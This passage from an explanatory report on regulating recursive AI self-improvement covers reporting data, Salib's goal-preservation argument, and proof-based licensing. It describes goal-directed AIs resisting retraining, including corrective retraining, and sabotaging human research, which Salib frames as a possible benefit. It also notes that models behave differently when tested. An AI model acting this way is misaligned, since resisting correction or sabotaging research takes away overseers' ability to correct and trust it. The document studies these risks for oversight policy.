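Much of the necessary information is private. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on how much companies spend on running AI for their own research, though OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Inspecting large training runs would not provide the missing information. By one estimate, final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and experiments used the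 rest.

| Data | Why a regulator needs it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Computing needed to reach a fixed score, year by year | To measure improvement in algorithms | Companies publish little about training runs since 2024 |
| Spending on researchers, experiments and AI agents | To separate help from AI from extra money and chips | Staff counts mix researchers with other employees |
| Progress by old and new models with equal staff and computing | To measure the gain in each round | A proper experiment is expensive |
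| Share of AI-made improvements that reach the next model, and how long this takes | To estimate χ and the length of a round | People and AI often develop an improvement together |
| Improvements that spread between companies | To find compounding across the industry | No single company has the data |
| Errors that pass review, and attempts by AI to subvert research | To check whether people still control the process | The count includes only what someone detects |

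The third row would provide the most direct evidence. A company could ask similar teams to improve the training of a small AI model, giving some teams its previous model and others its current one, with the same computing power and deadline. Repeating this with each new model would show whether the gains were growing or shrinking, at least for small-scale research. As a cheap substitute for experiments that vary staff and computing power, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both. The answers would be less reliable than experimental results, but they would help show whether AI labour or computing power was the bottleneck.

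Much of this is commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps with only industry-wide totals. Of their 14 proposed measures, they single out AI's role in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI to subvert research, how computing is divided between activities, and the share of research spending that goes to computing. A rise in computing's share of spending could mean that AI is replacing human researchers, but it could also mean that chips have become more expensive, so a regulator would have to read the measures together.

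### Whether a retrained successor is the same self

If a company retrains a model and releases it under a new number, it's debatable whether the old model has improved or the company has replaced it. The legal scholar Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that the difference matters little for an AI with goals of its own. People have reason to fear a more capable AI whose goals conflict with theirs, and an AI that can create a more capable AI has the same reason. (Salib uses words such as "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-directed system would act.)

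His example is an AI that earns rewards in training for making paper clips and ends up valuing bending metal. It then retrains itself with the same reward. The new version finds that casting clips is more efficient and comes to value casting instead. It makes more paper clips but no longer has the old version's goal. Researchers have seen similar mismatches between rewards and learned goals in practice. One AI that earned rewards only for opening chests learned to collect keys, and kept collecting them when it already had more than it could use.

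Copying the reward into a successor or retraining the original therefore doesn't guarantee that the resulting system will have the same goals. Salib sets aside the philosophical question of identity because the survival of its goals is what matters to an AI deciding whether to improve itself. A Gödel machine faces a formal version of the same problem because, by Löb's theorem, it cannot simply trust the proofs of its next version.

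A law can ignore identity too. Whether Claude Opus 4.8 is the same "self" as Opus 4.7 doesn't affect how much Opus 4.8 speeds up research. A test based on keeping the same weights would also be easy to avoid, because a company could start training each new model from random weights.

Salib then predicts a plateau. Understanding the danger seems easier than improving AI, and improving AI seems easier than making sure a successor keeps the right goals. AI systems of roughly human ability would therefore see the risk before they could remove it and prefer to wait.

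*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues the opposite, that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any goal. An AI could also start with less risky changes, such as faster hardware, better tools or temporary copies that do one job and then stop. Salib accepts that better hardware is relatively safe, but thinks a large increase in speed could still change a system's priorities and that copies could become rivals.

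Refusing to improve may not protect an AI's goals. If people are likely to replace the AI within months, its goals may be more likely to survive in a successor that it helped to design. Salib's argument is also worrying, because an AI that resists changes to its goals has a reason to resist retraining by people, including retraining meant to correct a fault. He suggests that such AIs might sabotage human research to prevent superintelligence, and treats this as a possible benefit.

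Salib's argument has little force for most of the systems in the table. A learned optimizer has no goals to protect, and people at the laboratories decide when to train a successor. Salib says in a footnote that narrow tools people use to improve AI are a serious danger, but that they are not self-improving in his sense. Even if he is right about what a goal-directed AI would choose, his argument gives no reason to expect a company to slow down.

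### Proof of benefit as a condition for permission

A regulator could require a system to prove that a change to itself would be beneficial before making it, as a Gödel machine must. AI's progress in mathematics has made this more practical.

A Gödel machine proves only that a rewrite is better by its own utility function, which may have nothing to do with safety. If a trading program's utility were its profit, it could prove that it would earn more by rewriting itself to manipulate the market. A better theorem prover would help it find more rewrites of this kind. The regulator would have to approve the utility function and the axioms as well as check the proof, and approving them would be the harder task.

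The regulator could instead ask for a proof that the new code gives the same outputs in less time, which would rule out new behaviour on the same inputs. But a system that does AI research in half the time can do twice as much of it, so the rule would allow some of the gains that a ban on compounding is meant to prevent.

A general requirement for proof would also block most useful changes, because engineers can usually support a change only with experiments. Supporters of a ban may see this as an advantage, since the requirement would stop nearly all self-modification, with a narrow exception for efficiency. It would be a serious drawback in a licensing system meant to let useful work continue.

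Tests could replace proofs, but they would have to be extensive. Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses takes about 30,000 independent trials without a failure, and each rewrite would need new trials. The trials must also resemble real use. Chan and colleagues note that advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and behave differently during tests.

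Proofs are more promising for the parts of a system that people want to keep fixed. A regulator could require a proof that no rewrite can change the approval rule, exceed a computing budget or disable the off switch. Engineers can describe these properties of software and hardware far more precisely than they can describe harm to people. Such a proof would show that people could still reject or reverse a rewrite, but not that the rewrite was safe.
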